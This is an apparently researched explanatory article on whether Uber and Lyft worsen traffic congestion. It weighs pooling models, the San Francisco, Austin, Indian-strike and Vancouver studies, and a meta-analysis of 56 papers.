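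Michalek, Armanios and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reached a more optimistic conclusion about incentives. Their *Policy Brief Series on Uber and Lyft in U.S. Cities* describes a model of a Chicago fleet that serves a given set of trips at the lowest private cost, including passengers' time and lost privacy. In the model, pooling reduced the costs that congestion, collisions and emissions impose on other people by 18 per cent. Charging the fleet for those costs increased pooling by only another 3 per cent, so private savings already provided most of the incentive.

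The two results can both be right. A fleet run to minimise total cost gains whenever two parties share a car efficiently, but a company that maximises revenue also has to consider the discount it gives for sharing. The Carnegie Mellon group acknowledges that forecasting and operating problems outside its model may discourage pooling. Passengers also may not be very responsive to price. After Chicago introduced a tax in January 2020 that favoured pooled rides, the group estimates that pooling rose by about 3 per cent on the affected downtown trips.

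Uber and Lyft suspended pooled rides in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Lyft later brought them back in some cities but dropped them again in 2023. Uber relaunched its service in 2022 as UberX Share. Few Californians were still pooling in 2023, so Schaller's pre-pandemic pooling rates are probably higher than today's.

### Would driverless cars make pooling work?

A robotaxi operator has a stronger reason to pool rides than Uber had, because it pays for the car's time and pooling saves it the cost of a second vehicle. It can also reroute its cars without asking a driver. But cheap driverless rides would compete with both transit and private cars. In *Simulation-based assessment of operational ridesharing strategies for shared autonomous vehicles*, Zhou, Agriesti and colleagues (2026) expect the convenience and low cost of on-demand services to attract travellers.

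Central control may not fix the detours either. *Rethinking Pooled Ride-Hailing as Large-Scale Simulations Reveal System Limits* tested three pooling algorithms in a simulated San Francisco Bay Area where ride-hailing had become very common. The study used BEAM, a model that simulates individual travellers and the traffic they create, and added software that moved empty cars towards demand.

In BEAM, pushing door-to-door pooling harder led to fewer passengers per car. Detours built up until fewer trips could be combined, and mileage and congestion got worse. Beyond certain points, empty driving and its knock-on effects began to dominate. The Manhattan simulations could not show this because they took travel times as given and did not let passengers choose another way to travel. BEAM is also a model, and this result comes from one region with an assumed level of demand, but it is closer than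 the Manhattan simulations to the conditions a large robotaxi fleet would face.

Schaller thinks driverless technology could do much more for traffic in shared vans and buses than in cars. The break-even formula supports this, since a car can't average 4.2 parties but a van can if enough people are going the same way.

### What the extra driving costs other people

More driving is only a rough measure of harm. Ward, Michalek and Samaras (2021), in *Air Pollution, Greenhouse Gas, and Traffic Externality Benefits and Costs*, found that moving a trip from a private car to Uber or Lyft raises external costs by 30 to 35 per cent, or 32 to 37 cents per trip.

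A ride-hailing car often produces less air pollution than a private car on the same trip because it is newer and its engine stays warm between passengers. Starting a cold engine releases a burst of pollution. Michalek and colleagues value the reduction in air pollution at 9 to 13 cents a trip, but the extra driving adds 45 cents in congestion, crashes, noise and climate damage.

Most of the 45 cents comes from traffic. Gizmodo reports that congestion, crashes and noise cost other people about $1 for each ride-hail trip, compared with 60 cents for the same trip by private car. Bloomberg CityLab (2021) attributes the difference to driving without passengers, which also raised fuel use and greenhouse gas emissions by roughly 20 per cent.

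The 32 to 37 cents applies only to passengers who would otherwise have driven. For those who would have taken transit, walked or cycled, Ward and colleagues found an added cost about three times as high, roughly $1 a trip.

Pooling could turn the cost into a benefit if the passengers came from private cars. In an early version of the model, published in Ward (2020), *The Energy and Environmental Effects of New and Future Mobility*, the break-even point was about 40 per cent of trips pooled. This is lower than Schaller's 85 per cent mainly because Ward, unlike Schaller, assumed that pooled passengers would each have driven their own cars. The early version also had a higher cost for an average unpooled trip than the later one, 57 cents, so its break-even point is best taken as approximate.

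These estimates use average costs per mile. When Ward assumed that an extra mile on a busy road could cost up to 60 per cent more than an average one, the net cost of switching to ride-hailing rose by 27 per cent. The higher net cost may be more realistic in city centres, where ride-hailing is concentrated.

Ward and colleagues estimate that zero-emission vehicles would reduce the added cost by only 16 to 17 per cent, leaving about 27 to 31 cents a trip. A robotaxi that crashed less often than a human driver would reduce it further, but its empty miles would take up as much road as those of a human-driven car.

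## Did ride-hailing slow traffic in the cities where it was measured?

Ride-hailing probably slowed traffic in San Francisco, where the best estimate is that it cut average weekday speeds by about 9 per cent. When ride-hailing drivers went on strike in three Indian cities, traffic sped up, most of all in crowded districts at busy hours. The effect in Austin was smaller and less certain. Studies that average over much larger areas of the United States find small changes, but not all in the same direction.

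To find the effect on traffic and not just on mileage, researchers have to measure speeds and estimate what they would have been without ride-hailing.

### San Francisco with the apps removed

Erhardt and colleagues compared traffic in late 2010, when they assumed there were no ride-hailing cars, with traffic in late 2016. The city gained about 71,000 residents and 158,000 jobs over that period, so traffic would have slowed anyway. They tried to separate the effect of that growth from the effect of ride-hailing on each stretch of road.

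The team first needed to know where the cars went. Uber and Lyft reported their trips to the state regulator, but city planners couldn't see the reports (Stein 2019, *Why is your Uber or Lyft stuck in traffic?*). The team therefore used the positions of available cars, which the Northeastern researchers had collected from the apps. It assumed that each car took the shortest route, allowing for traffic, from where it disappeared from the app to where it reappeared. This gave a count of ride-hailing cars, pickups and drop-offs on each stretch of road at five times of day.

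The speeds came from INRIX, which collects them from GPS devices in vehicles. The team used weekdays in the same six weeks of November and December in both years. The final data covered 1,450 stretches of road, most of them about three blocks long. INRIX covers roads that carry about 70 per cent of the city's driving, but it leaves out many side streets.

To estimate the counterfactual, the team used SF-CHAMP, the model that San Francisco uses to plan its roads and transit. It simulates where, when and how about 7.5 million Bay Area residents travel each day. Its makers had calibrated this version to 2010, so it contained no ride-hailing. The team entered the actual population, jobs and street layouts of 2016 to estimate the traffic that the city's growth would have produced if people had kept making travel choices as they did in 2010.

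The team then took a volume-delay formula like the Bureau of Public Roads one given earlier and ran it backwards, which turns a measured travel time into the number of cars that would explain it:

V = C((T/T₀ − 1)/α)^(1/β)

As before, T₀ is the travel time on a clear road and C is the road's capacity. In the Bureau's version, the constants α and β are 0.15 and 4. With those values, a road that takes 10 minutes when clear but is now taking 13.1 minutes must have traffic 20 per cent above capacity.

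The last step was a regression on the change in this implied traffic between 2010 and 2016. Leaving out a correction for roadworks, the result was

change in implied traffic = 0.92 × growth in the travel model + 0.69 × ride-hailing cars + effect of their stops

The regression uses fixed effects, so it compares each stretch of road at each time of day only with itself between the two years. A steep hill or badly timed signal that was there in both years can't distort the result.

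The city's growth alone did not explain the slowing, though it should have if ride-hailing had made no difference. When the team left out the ride-hailing terms, implied traffic grew 78 per cent more than the travel model predicted. When it included them, the coefficient on the model's growth was 0.92, close enough to 1 that the gap could be chance.

### What each car displaced, and what each stop cost

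The coefficient of 0.69 means that each ride-hailing car on a stretch of road added, on average, 0.69 of a car to the traffic, because it displaced 0.31 of another car. The coefficient would be 0 if ride-hailing only replaced other driving and 1 if it replaced none. The standard error is 0.07, so the data rule out both values by a wide margin.

This figure is consistent with the surveys. In the notation used earlier, each mile that a fleet drives removes s(1 − d) miles of other driving, where d is the empty share and s is the share of passenger miles that replaces driving. Setting this equal to 0.31 gives an s of 39 per cent if a fifth of the fleet's miles are empty, and 47 per cent if a third are. In surveys, between 39 and 57 per cent of riders said they would otherwise have gone by car. The agreement is reassuring because road speeds and passengers' answers are very different kinds of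 evidence.

Erhardt's statement to Stein that "two-thirds of the TNC trips are adding new vehicles to the road" is slightly too strong. The coefficient measures cars on the road, including empty ones, and on the figures above only 53 to 61 per cent of passenger miles came from people who would not otherwise have gone by car.

Pickups and drop-offs also had a large effect. Each one disrupted the kerb lane for an average of 145 seconds on major arterials (the main through roads) and 79 seconds on minor arterials. Getting in or out takes only about a minute, but any queue behind the car needs time to clear after it leaves.

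The estimated disruption from stops is large. If each stop blocks a lane for the equivalent of 145 seconds, a lane that can carry 800 cars an hour loses room for 32 of them per stop, and 25 stops an hour would use up all of its capacity. Some of the disruption may come from delivery vans and double-parked cars on the same blocks, so the estimate of ride-hailing's combined effect is easier to trust than the split between driving and stopping.

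Erhardt and colleagues then ran the fitted model for 2016 with the ride-hailing terms set to zero:

| Average weekday | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing | 2016 with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 4.92 million | 5.28 million (+7%) | 5.56 million (+13%) |
| Vehicle hours of delay | 64,900 | 79,400 (+22%) | 105,400 (+62%) |
| Average speed | 24.0 mph | 22.9 mph | 20.9 mph |
| Time to allow for a trip of ten minutes on a clear road | 18.3 minutes | 19.4 minutes | 21.2 minutes |

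The bottom row gives the time a driver must allow to arrive on time four days out of five. Ride-hailing added 5 per cent to the miles driven but 33 per cent to the delay, because many of the extra cars drove and stopped on streets that were already full.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) paid for the study, as Erhardt and colleagues disclose, and some of its staff helped write it. SFCTA's *TNCs and Congestion* (2018), an earlier report on the same research, attributes 51 per cent of the growth in delay to ride-hailing. The table above implies 64 per cent, since removing the ride-hailing cars eliminates 25,900 of the 40,500 extra hours.

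The difference probably arises because the delay attributed to each cause depends on the order in which the causes are counted. If growth in people and jobs is counted first, it accounts for 14,600 hours, and ride-hailing adds another 25,900. If ride-hailing were counted first, it would be added to emptier roads and account for less of the delay, and growth would account for more. The same SFCTA report puts ride-hailing's share of all delay at 25 per cent, which matches the table.

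The effect varied widely across San Francisco and by time of day. SFCTA attributes to ride-hailing up to 73 per cent of the increase in congestion in the financial district, but very little of the increase in the west and south of the city. Delay in the morning and evening peaks rose by about half, compared with an estimated rise of about a fifth without ride-hailing. The effect was disproportionately large later in the evening. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that ride-hailing accounted for nearly all of the extra evening congestion on Valencia Street, a strip of bars and restaurants. Lyft had already moved its pickups on part of the street to side roads.

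### Tourists and delivery vans

Uber told KQED that the 2018 report had ignored "the spike in tourism or the growth of freight deliveries". Lyft called the report flawed, and raised the same two omissions when the paper came out in 2019. Uber was less combative by then, telling FreightWaves, a freight news site, that studies disagree about the causes of congestion but almost everyone agrees on the solution.

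Tourism is a weak alternative explanation for the slower traffic in San Francisco. Visitors made 4.5 per cent of trips within the city in 2010, and their number grew by 22 per cent over the next six years. That growth adds at most 1 per cent to all trips, and many visitors walk, take transit or use ride-hailing. Erhardt and colleagues conclude that tourism could have raised the number of vehicle trips by a fraction of 1 per cent, while ride-hailing accounted for 15 per cent of vehicle trips.

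Their answer on deliveries is weaker. In their model, truck traffic grows with employment, but the model doesn't include the shift to online shopping, and they had no data on delivery vans. They point out that a van may replace several shopping trips by car. They also argue that deliveries could explain the result only if deliveries had grown on the same streets and at the same hours as ride-hailing.

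That argument is strongest in the evening, when ride-hailing's effect was disproportionately large and vans make few deliveries to shops and offices. Restaurant deliveries are a more plausible alternative explanation for the evening slowdown, since those drivers work at dinner time in the same neighbourhoods. A growing nightlife district might also attract more private cars along with more Ubers, and a travel model based on residents and jobs would miss that extra traffic.

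The published regression also has no term for a slowdown common to every street. If drivers everywhere had become slower for some unrelated reason, the ride-hailing coefficients would include part of that change. This probably doesn't overturn the finding, but it makes the exact share of delay less certain than the standard errors imply.

New York's city government concluded in 2016 that ride-hailing had not driven the recent rise in congestion. According to Erhardt and colleagues, the city relied on a projection that app rides would largely replace yellow-taxi rides, and on a lack of evidence that stops held up traffic. In San Francisco, app rides replaced some taxi and car trips, but this offset only part of the traffic they added, and their stops contributed substantially to congestion. Schaller told Stein that the downtown findings were very similar to his own in midtown Manhattan.

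### Austin after Uber and Lyft left

The effect of ride-hailing on traffic is much easier to estimate when the service suddenly leaves a city, since the city's population and jobs hardly change in a few weeks. Uber and Lyft left Austin on 9 May 2016, two days after voters upheld a city ordinance that required drivers to give fingerprints.

Tarduno (2022), in *Essays in Environmental and Public Economics*, measured how traffic responded using the city's Bluetooth sensors, which gave consistent readings for 79 stretches of road. The sensors sit in traffic-signal cabinets, detect passing phones and car systems, and time them from one sensor to the next. Traffic may change every May when the university term ends, so he compared the change around 9 May 2016 with the change around the same date in 2015, when both companies kept operating.

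Between 7 am and 7 pm, journeys took 2.3 per cent less time after the companies left, or about four seconds less per mile. The p-value was 0.2, so if their exit had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in five. Taken at face value, the estimate is compatible with traffic having been anywhere from 1 per cent faster to 6 per cent slower with ride-hailing.

Tarduno got a clearer result by testing for a sudden jump in speeds on 9 May itself. Daytime journeys became 4.5 per cent quicker (p = 0.003). He repeated the test for 134 other dates on which no ride-hailing company had left, and only five showed a bigger improvement.

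The gain faded over the summer. RideAustin and other small companies moved in, and by the seventeenth week traffic had returned to its old pattern. If those companies had replaced 41 per cent of the lost trips from the outset, as a survey from that November might suggest, the full effect of ride-hailing would be 7.6 per cent. Tarduno treats this as an upper limit, because the newcomers were probably smaller at the start.

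Tarduno also checked less obvious explanations. For instance, if former passengers had started cycling, their phones might have confused the Bluetooth sensors, but a comparison with sensors that measure vehicles directly showed no sign of this. The largest improvement came between 11 am and 2 pm, with little change in the evening rush, which is puzzling because ride-hailing in San Francisco slowed traffic in both peaks and later in the evening. He suggests that ride-hailing cars may have made up more of the traffic at midday, or that their passengers were more likely to share rides in the evening.

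Tarduno values the lost time at $33 million to $52 million a year, or 4 to 6 per cent of Austin's congestion costs. The lower figure is not statistically significant. He estimates that passengers gained a similar amount from the service, $47 million to $73 million. On these figures, ride-hailing mostly moved benefits from other road users to its own passengers.

The test covers less than three months without the ride-hailing companies, so it can't show what would happen if they stayed away. Some people who had managed without a car would eventually buy one, and their driving would undo some of the improvement in traffic. Ride-hailing may therefore slow Austin's traffic less in the long run than in the short run.

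### Driver strikes in India

Agarwal, Mani and Telang (2023), in *The Impact of Ride-hailing Services on Congestion*, studied even shorter interruptions, when Ola and Uber drivers went on strike in Mumbai in October 2018 and in Delhi and Bengaluru at other times. The researchers recorded Google Maps travel times between many pairs of places every half-hour for eight to ten months, so they could compare the strikes with ordinary days in the same city. For Mumbai, they also used Pune, where drivers kept working, to check that traffic had not improved across the region for some other reason.

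The strike reduced congestion by about 3.5 per cent on average across the whole city and all hours, according to Agarwal and Mani's article on the research, *When Cabs Head Nowhere*. The effect was much larger in the most congested areas during the busiest hours, where *The Impact of Ride-Hailing Services on Congestion* reports that travel times fell by 10.1 to 14.8 per cent. A fall of that size would cut a 40-minute journey to between 34 and 36 minutes.

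The researchers found suggestive evidence for several causes: empty cars disappeared from the streets, some passengers took transit, and direct routes through the centre became usable again, which shortened journeys for drivers who normally went around it. Agarwal and Mani describe cabs cruising empty in search of passengers as specific to India, which is hard to reconcile with the figures from Toronto or California. India differs in that most of its ride-hailing drivers work full time, so a strike removes cars that would have been out for much of the day.

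Traffic improved during a strike in each of three cities but not in Pune, and few explanations other than the reduction in ride-hailing fit that pattern. But the improvement during a strike exaggerates what a city would gain from permanent restrictions, because passengers can put off a journey for a few days and have no time to buy a car. The researchers interpret their figures as the maximum gain from curbing ride-hailing.

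### Averages over larger areas

Other researchers have compared many American cities, using the different dates when ride-hailing arrived in each. Diao, Kong and Zhao (2021), in *Impacts of transportation network companies on urban mobility*, found that ride-hailing made congestion 0.9 per cent more intense and made it last 4.5 per cent longer. They measured intensity as travel time in traffic divided by travel time on a clear road, and duration as the hours in which roads were congested.

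The traffic data covered 44 metropolitan areas. The researchers suggest that surge pricing may discourage rides when traffic is heaviest, which would spread congestion over more hours without making the peak much worse. Their data contain no fares, so this is a guess.

Li, Hong and Zhang (2016), in *An empirical analysis of on-demand ride sharing and traffic congestion*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They used annual congestion figures for 87 urban areas from 2004 to 2014 and found that total delay was about 1.2 per cent lower after Uber arrived. Their university, Arizona State, announced the result in ASU Now under the headline *ASU team first to prove Uber eases traffic congestion* (2016). In the paper, they claim only "reasonable evidence". They estimated that the ratio of peak to clear-road travel time, which is similar to Diao and colleagues' measure of intensity, fell by about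 0.2 per cent, with a p-value of 0.12.

Erhardt and colleagues criticise Li and colleagues' design for averaging over whole urban areas, although most ride-hailing takes place downtown, and for recording only whether Uber was present, not how much people used it. Li and colleagues themselves report that Uber entered Phoenix in October 2012 but attracted little attention there until around 2014, the last year of their data. Much of their data covers traffic in cities where few people had yet taken an Uber.

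These criticisms are fair, but they explain why a study would find a small increase in congestion better than why it would find a decrease. Suppose ride-hailing lengthened journeys by 10 per cent in a downtown with a tenth of an area's traffic, and had no effect anywhere else. The average increase for the area would be 1 per cent, close to Diao and colleagues' figure, but averaging alone would not turn it into a decrease.

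Uber may have chosen cities because of their traffic, so Li and colleagues used unemployment to predict where it would launch, reasoning that people without jobs might become drivers. The resulting estimate implies that Uber's arrival cut delay by more than half, which is implausible because people would have noticed such a large drop. Unemployment also affects traffic directly, because people without jobs don't commute, so this method can't isolate Uber's effect.

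The researchers also could not test why Uber might have reduced congestion. Some of their evidence that Uber leads people to give up cars comes from research on car-sharing clubs, whose members borrow a car and drive it themselves.

A study of California freeways may help explain the disagreement. In *Do ride-hailing services worsen freeway congestion and air quality?*, Krishnamurthy and Ngo used hourly sensor data from 2009 to 2015. After Uber arrived, weekday delay fell by about 13 per cent in the average county and speeds rose by 2.5 per cent. But delay increased in the five most populous counties and during the evening rush. An average that gives a rural county the same weight as Los Angeles could therefore show an improvement even if traffic got worse where most people live.

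The average is hard to attribute to Uber. Krishnamurthy and Ngo also found that freeway mileage rose by 8 per cent. Ride-hailing added about 5 per cent to mileage in San Francisco, where people used it heavily, so it is unlikely to have added more than that to freeway mileage in the average Californian county by 2015. Something else probably changed in the counties that Uber entered. The contrast between large and small counties is more informative and fits the pattern within San Francisco.

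### The results on one scale

The effect of ride-hailing in San Francisco looks larger when stated as delay than as speed or trip time. Ride-hailing accounted for nearly two-thirds of the growth in delay, and left the city with a third more delay than it would otherwise have had. It lowered the average speed by about 9 per cent, from 22.9 to 20.9 mph, so a three-mile trip took about 8 minutes 37 seconds instead of 7 minutes 52.

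All of these figures come from the same estimate. The percentages for delay are larger because delay was only about a third of travel time to begin with. An extra 45 seconds on a three-mile trip is a minor nuisance for one driver, but across the city it added up to nearly 26,000 hours every weekday.

The table shows each result as the change in travel time that ride-hailing caused, compared with no ride-hailing. A plus sign means slower traffic. The Indian figures are a little higher than those above because they use the shorter journey times during the strikes as the baseline.

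| Study | Where and when | Change in travel time | What the design can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erhardt and colleagues | San Francisco's main roads, weekdays | +10% | Lasting differences between streets; growth in residents and jobs, if the travel model is right |
| Tarduno | Austin, 7 am to 7 pm | +2.3%, or about +4.5% from the sudden jump | Slow trends; changes that happen every May |
| Agarwal and Mani | Indian cities, all areas and hours | About +3.6% | Slow trends; for Mumbai, changes that also affected Pune |
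| Agarwal and colleagues | Indian cities, busiest areas and hours | +11% to +17% | The same |
| Diao and colleagues | 44 American metropolitan areas | +0.9% | Lasting differences between areas; national trends |
| Li and colleagues | 87 American urban areas, peak hours | −0.2%, not significant | The same |
| Krishnamurthy and Ngo | California freeways, weekdays | −2.4% | Lasting differences between counties; statewide trends |

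The comparisons of metropolitan areas and counties can't rule out local changes that coincided with Uber's arrival. The measured effect is around 1 per cent, and a new employer or a rise in incomes could easily change traffic by as much. The Austin and Indian studies are far less vulnerable to this problem, and both found that traffic moved faster without ride-hailing.

Ride-hailing's effect on journey times was about four times as large in San Francisco as in Austin, but San Francisco also had far more ride-hailing. There, it added a net 279,000 miles of driving a day on the roads in the study. If each mile driven by a ride-hailing car added 0.69 miles to the total, those cars drove about 405,000 miles a day, or 7 per cent of all traffic. Tarduno estimates that Uber and Lyft made up only 1.5 per cent of vehicle trips in Austin. For each percentage point of traffic that it made up, ride-hailing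 increased journey times by about 1.3 per cent in San Francisco and 1.5 per cent in Austin.

The match is partly luck, because the Austin estimate is very imprecise and one share is of miles while the other is of trips. Still, the results from the two cities are consistent. The effect of a service that makes up 1.5 per cent of traffic should be hard to detect, even if each of its cars does as much harm as one in San Francisco.

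## Why is the average estimated effect close to zero?

Ride-hailing seems to slow traffic in dense cities and to make little difference in sprawling ones, so the average effect across many places is small. Many of the studies behind that average also used methods that could easily miss a moderate effect. The average is good evidence against the claim that ride-hailing slows traffic in every city, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero in any particular city.

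*VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2025) makes the best case against the claim that ride-hailing generally does harm. It studies Vancouver, which kept ride-hailing out for years after similar cities had it, and then pools estimates from 56 papers. Hall cites this meta-analysis in the 2026 review.

### Vancouver without Uber

Uber planned to launch in Vancouver in November 2012. British Columbia's Passenger Transportation Board told the company that it counted as a limousine service and would have to charge at least C$75 a trip, however short. Uber and Lyft stayed out until January 2020.

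Large cities without ride-hailing are hard to find, because UberX or Lyft reached 46 of the 50 biggest metropolitan areas in the United States and Canada within 22 months. A researcher estimating the effect in 2015 may have to compare New York and Los Angeles with Buffalo and Iowa City, where traffic would probably have changed differently even without ride-hailing. Vancouver is a better match for the early cities, and Uber wanted to operate there, holding a hiring fair for drivers in 2014.

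Cairncross and colleagues argue that British Columbia's board acted to protect the taxi trade. Vancouver had about half as many taxis per head as Toronto, and access to a licence that the city issued for C$522 sold for C$800,000. If the board had acted because traffic was getting worse, Vancouver would be a poor comparison.

They first compared Vancouver with three similar cities. The table shows how much each city's average yearly growth in transit ridership and congestion changed after Uber arrived, minus the change in Vancouver over the same years.

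| Comparison city | Uber arrived | Transit ridership, percentage points a year | Congestion, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2013 | +4.1 | +6.4 |
| Toronto | 2014 | +1.8 | −5.0 |
| Portland, Oregon | 2015 | −3.8 | −4.0 |

Uber appears to have made congestion worse in Seattle but eased it in Toronto and Portland, so a researcher could find either effect by choosing which city to study.

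### Building a synthetic Vancouver

A method called synthetic control takes that choice away from the researcher. Researchers usually use it to combine cities that didn't adopt a policy into a stand-in for one that did. Cairncross and colleagues did the reverse, using places where Uber or Lyft arrived in 2013 to build a stand-in for Vancouver with ride-hailing.

Each place j gets a weight, wⱼ. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A computer chooses them so that the weighted average matches Vancouver's record up to 2012 as closely as possible. After 2012, the same weighted average serves as an estimate of how Vancouver would have changed with ride-hailing:

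effect in year t = Σ wⱼYⱼₜ − Yₜ for the real Vancouver

Here Y is growth since 2012, measured in logarithms. For congestion, Denver has a weight of 0.54 and Boston 0.36, with very little for anywhere else. If congestion rose by 20 per cent in Boston and 10 per cent everywhere else, synthetic Vancouver's would rise by about 13.6 per cent. If the real Vancouver's rose by 8 per cent, the estimated effect would be the difference, 5.6 percentage points. For transit, the largest weights went to San Diego and Oklahoma City, whose combined ridership had grown much as Vancouver's had.

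On average, ride-hailing raised transit ridership by an estimated 1.3 per cent (confidence interval −1.3 to +4.1 per cent) and congestion by an estimated 6.5 per cent (−6.1 to +20.7 per cent). To see how often chance produces gaps this large between a real city and its synthetic version, the team repeated the analysis with each comparison city in Vancouver's place. About two-thirds of the gaps were at least as large as Vancouver's, relative to how well the synthetic city had matched the real one beforehand.

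The estimates for congestion were above 10 per cent in each of the first three years, close to zero in 2016 and 2017, and 5.7 per cent in 2019. Cairncross and colleagues reason that a real effect would have grown as more people used ride-hailing, so the true effect is probably small. But the same pattern shows how noisy the method is. It produced a gap of 11 per cent in 2013, when Uber can hardly have changed traffic that much, so a real effect of 5 per cent would be hard to detect.

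### What Vancouver can rule out

The 20.7 per cent increase is in a congestion index, which measures the extra time that an average trip takes compared with a clear road, so travel time itself rises by much less. Suppose a trip that takes 20 minutes on a clear road takes 26 minutes in traffic, which gives an index of 30. Raising the index by 20.7 per cent makes the trip 27 minutes 14 seconds, or about 5 per cent longer. With a starting index of 30, the interval for the change in travel time runs from roughly −1.4 to +4.8 per cent.

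Vancouver's result is therefore compatible with the finding that ride-hailing lengthened journeys in Austin by 2.3 per cent, or perhaps 4.5. It appears to rule out a slowdown as large as San Francisco's 10 per cent, at least on average across the whole metropolitan area.

Even that may be too strong, because the intervals have an odd pattern. In log units, the congestion estimate is 0.063 and its interval runs from −0.063 to 0.188, or from minus the estimate to three times the estimate. The intervals for transit, bus and rail have the same proportions. A small estimate therefore gets a narrow interval however noisy the data are. The yearly transit estimates swung from +8 to −9 per cent, yet the interval for their average is only about five points wide. The pattern may come from the way the calculation searches for the limits. The comparison with other cities' gaps is probably a better guide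 to the uncertainty.

The congestion match also uses only three years of data, 2010 to 2012, and many mixtures of the 21 available areas could fit those years about equally well. The team had to combine figures from two companies, Inrix and TomTom, whose measures of the change in congestion from 2012 to 2013 had a correlation of only about 0.1.

When the team assumed that Uber would have arrived in 2014, as it did in Toronto and Montreal, the estimated increase in congestion rose to 16 per cent and the estimated effect on transit became a 5.7 per cent fall. Neither estimate is statistically significant. The results still depended on the assumed arrival year, even though synthetic control had removed the need to choose a comparison city.

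### Fifty-six papers, one average

Cairncross and colleagues screened 2,597 articles for their meta-analysis and kept 56. The first column of results below shows the full range of estimates, and the second shows an average weighted towards the more precise ones.

| Outcome | Lowest to highest estimate | Weighted mean | 95% interval | Estimates in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit ridership, all types | −38.9% to +146.0% | −1.7% | −3.8% to +0.4% | 21 |
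| Bus ridership | −11.3% to +3.1% | −4.3% | −7.2% to −1.3% | 8 |
| Rail ridership | −3.0% to +146.0% | +2.3% | 0.0% to +4.7% | 7 |
| Travel time | −4.5% to +29.0% | −0.9% | −2.7% to +0.8% | 9 |
| Distance driven | −0.9% to +83.5% | −0.4% | −0.9% to +0.2% | 4 |

Only the means for bus and rail are statistically significant. The bus mean is negative and the rail mean is positive, which helps to explain why the overall figure for transit is so small. In American studies alone, the loss for buses is 3.4 per cent and still significant, but the gain for rail shrinks to 1 per cent and could be due to chance.

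There is little sign that a preference for publishing dramatic results has skewed these averages. About a third of the papers found no significant main effect, and these were slightly more likely than the rest to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Less precise studies didn't report systematically larger effects.

The means for traffic rest on few estimates because the calculation needs standard errors, which many papers don't report. The simple averages of all 12 estimates for each measure are higher, at +2.8 per cent for travel time and +14.5 per cent for distance. The distance average isn't a better guide, because it includes the Denver driver's 83.5 per cent, which is the extra driving per ride-hail trip and not a change in the city's traffic.

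The weighting also favours studies of large areas. Each estimate gets a weight of

1/(v + τ²)

where v is the square of its standard error and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. Diao and colleagues have a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points for travel time. Austin's is about 1.8. If τ were 2, Diao and colleagues' estimate would get nearly twice the weight of Austin's.

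A small standard error doesn't show that ride-hailing caused the change, and its sudden exit from Austin is much better evidence of that. Cairncross and colleagues chose not to judge which methods are more credible, because disciplines disagree. That avoids one source of bias, but a well-designed natural experiment then gets no more weight than an equally precise comparison of very different cities.

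### A busy centre in a large region

Ride-hailing makes up a tiny part of the driving in most metropolitan areas. Uber and Lyft hired the transport consultancy Fehr & Peers to work out their combined share in September 2018. Balding, Whinery and colleagues (2019), in *Estimated TNC Share of VMT in Six US Metropolitan Regions*, report these figures, which include empty miles:

| Region | Share of driving in the region | Share in the central county |
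|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Boston | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Washington, DC | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Chicago | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Los Angeles | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Seattle | 1.1% | 1.9% |

A regional average can greatly dilute a downtown effect. The city of San Francisco accounts for only 6 per cent of the driving in its region, so a 10 per cent increase in travel time confined to the city would raise the regional average by about 0.6 per cent, counting every mile equally. That is well inside the interval around the meta-analysis's mean for travel time.

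Averaging over the day has a similar effect. Vancouver's index covers all hours, so quieter traffic at other times could offset a worse evening rush. Krishnamurthy and Ngo found roughly this pattern on California's freeways. In the published version of their study, they estimate a net congestion cost of $1.4 million to $13.9 million for the places and hours that were already the most congested.

### What an arrival date leaves out

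Erhardt and colleagues criticised the 2016 study for recording whether Uber was present but not how much people used it. The same criticism applies to most comparisons between cities.

Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, tested whether it matters if ride-hailing is measured by when Uber arrived in an area or by how much people used it. Uber gave them monthly trip data for neighbourhoods across the United States, except in New York and Seattle. Arrival dates explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in use. Estimates based on arrival dates showed a mixture of increases and decreases in fatal crashes, none of them significant, while those based on actual trips showed a consistent fall, equivalent to about 6 per cent of alcohol-related deaths. The study doesn't cover congestion, but a crude measure of ride-hailing could hide an effect on traffic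 in the same way.

Another problem is that Uber entered different cities in different years. Many of these comparisons use the standard difference-in-differences regression, like the one given earlier for transit ridership, and researchers usually read its coefficient β as Uber's average effect. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* why β may not equal that average.

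The regression compares cities that have just got Uber with cities that do not yet have it, which is valid if their traffic would otherwise have changed in parallel. But it also compares them with cities that already have Uber. Suppose Uber raises congestion by 1 per cent in its first year and by a total of 3 per cent in its second, and it reaches city A in 2013 and city B in 2014. Between those years, congestion rises by two percentage points in A and by one point in B. Comparing B with A therefore suggests that Uber reduced congestion in B by one point, although it raised congestion in both cities. In extreme cases, β can be negative even when the true effect is positive everywhere.

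Diao and colleagues' study is vulnerable to this problem. All 44 areas in their congestion data got ride-hailing between 2012 and 2016, and the estimated increase in congested hours grew from about 5 per cent in the first year to 21 per cent after four years. Newer methods leave out the misleading comparisons, and Hall thinks rerunning older studies with them could change the results.

The choice of method can greatly change the estimate, even with the same data. In a check that left out cities with major Uber offices, Diao and colleagues found a 0.6 per cent increase in travel time with the standard regression. When they used distance from the nearest of those offices to predict when ride-hailing would arrive, the increase was 20 per cent. The larger figure isn't reliable because, as the researchers acknowledge, Uber may have put its offices near promising markets.

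### Which cities have a problem?

Cairncross and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on local conditions and is probably small for mid-sized American and Canadian cities. The meta-analysis could also be read as showing that the true effect is zero everywhere and that the differences between studies are noise, but they reject this because effects also vary between places within the same study. They warn against applying one city's result to another.

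The clearest difference found so far is between compact and sprawling cities. Li, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *How Do On‐demand Ridesharing Services Affect Traffic Congestion?*, found that Uber significantly increased congestion in compact American urban areas, with marginal evidence of a decrease in sprawling ones. Three of the four researchers had also written the 2016 paper that found Uber eased traffic. According to Cairncross and colleagues, the 2022 study estimated that the time a driver must allow to be on time 19 days out of 20 rose by 20 per cent in the most compact areas and fell by 10 per cent in the least compact, though the fall was not significant. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

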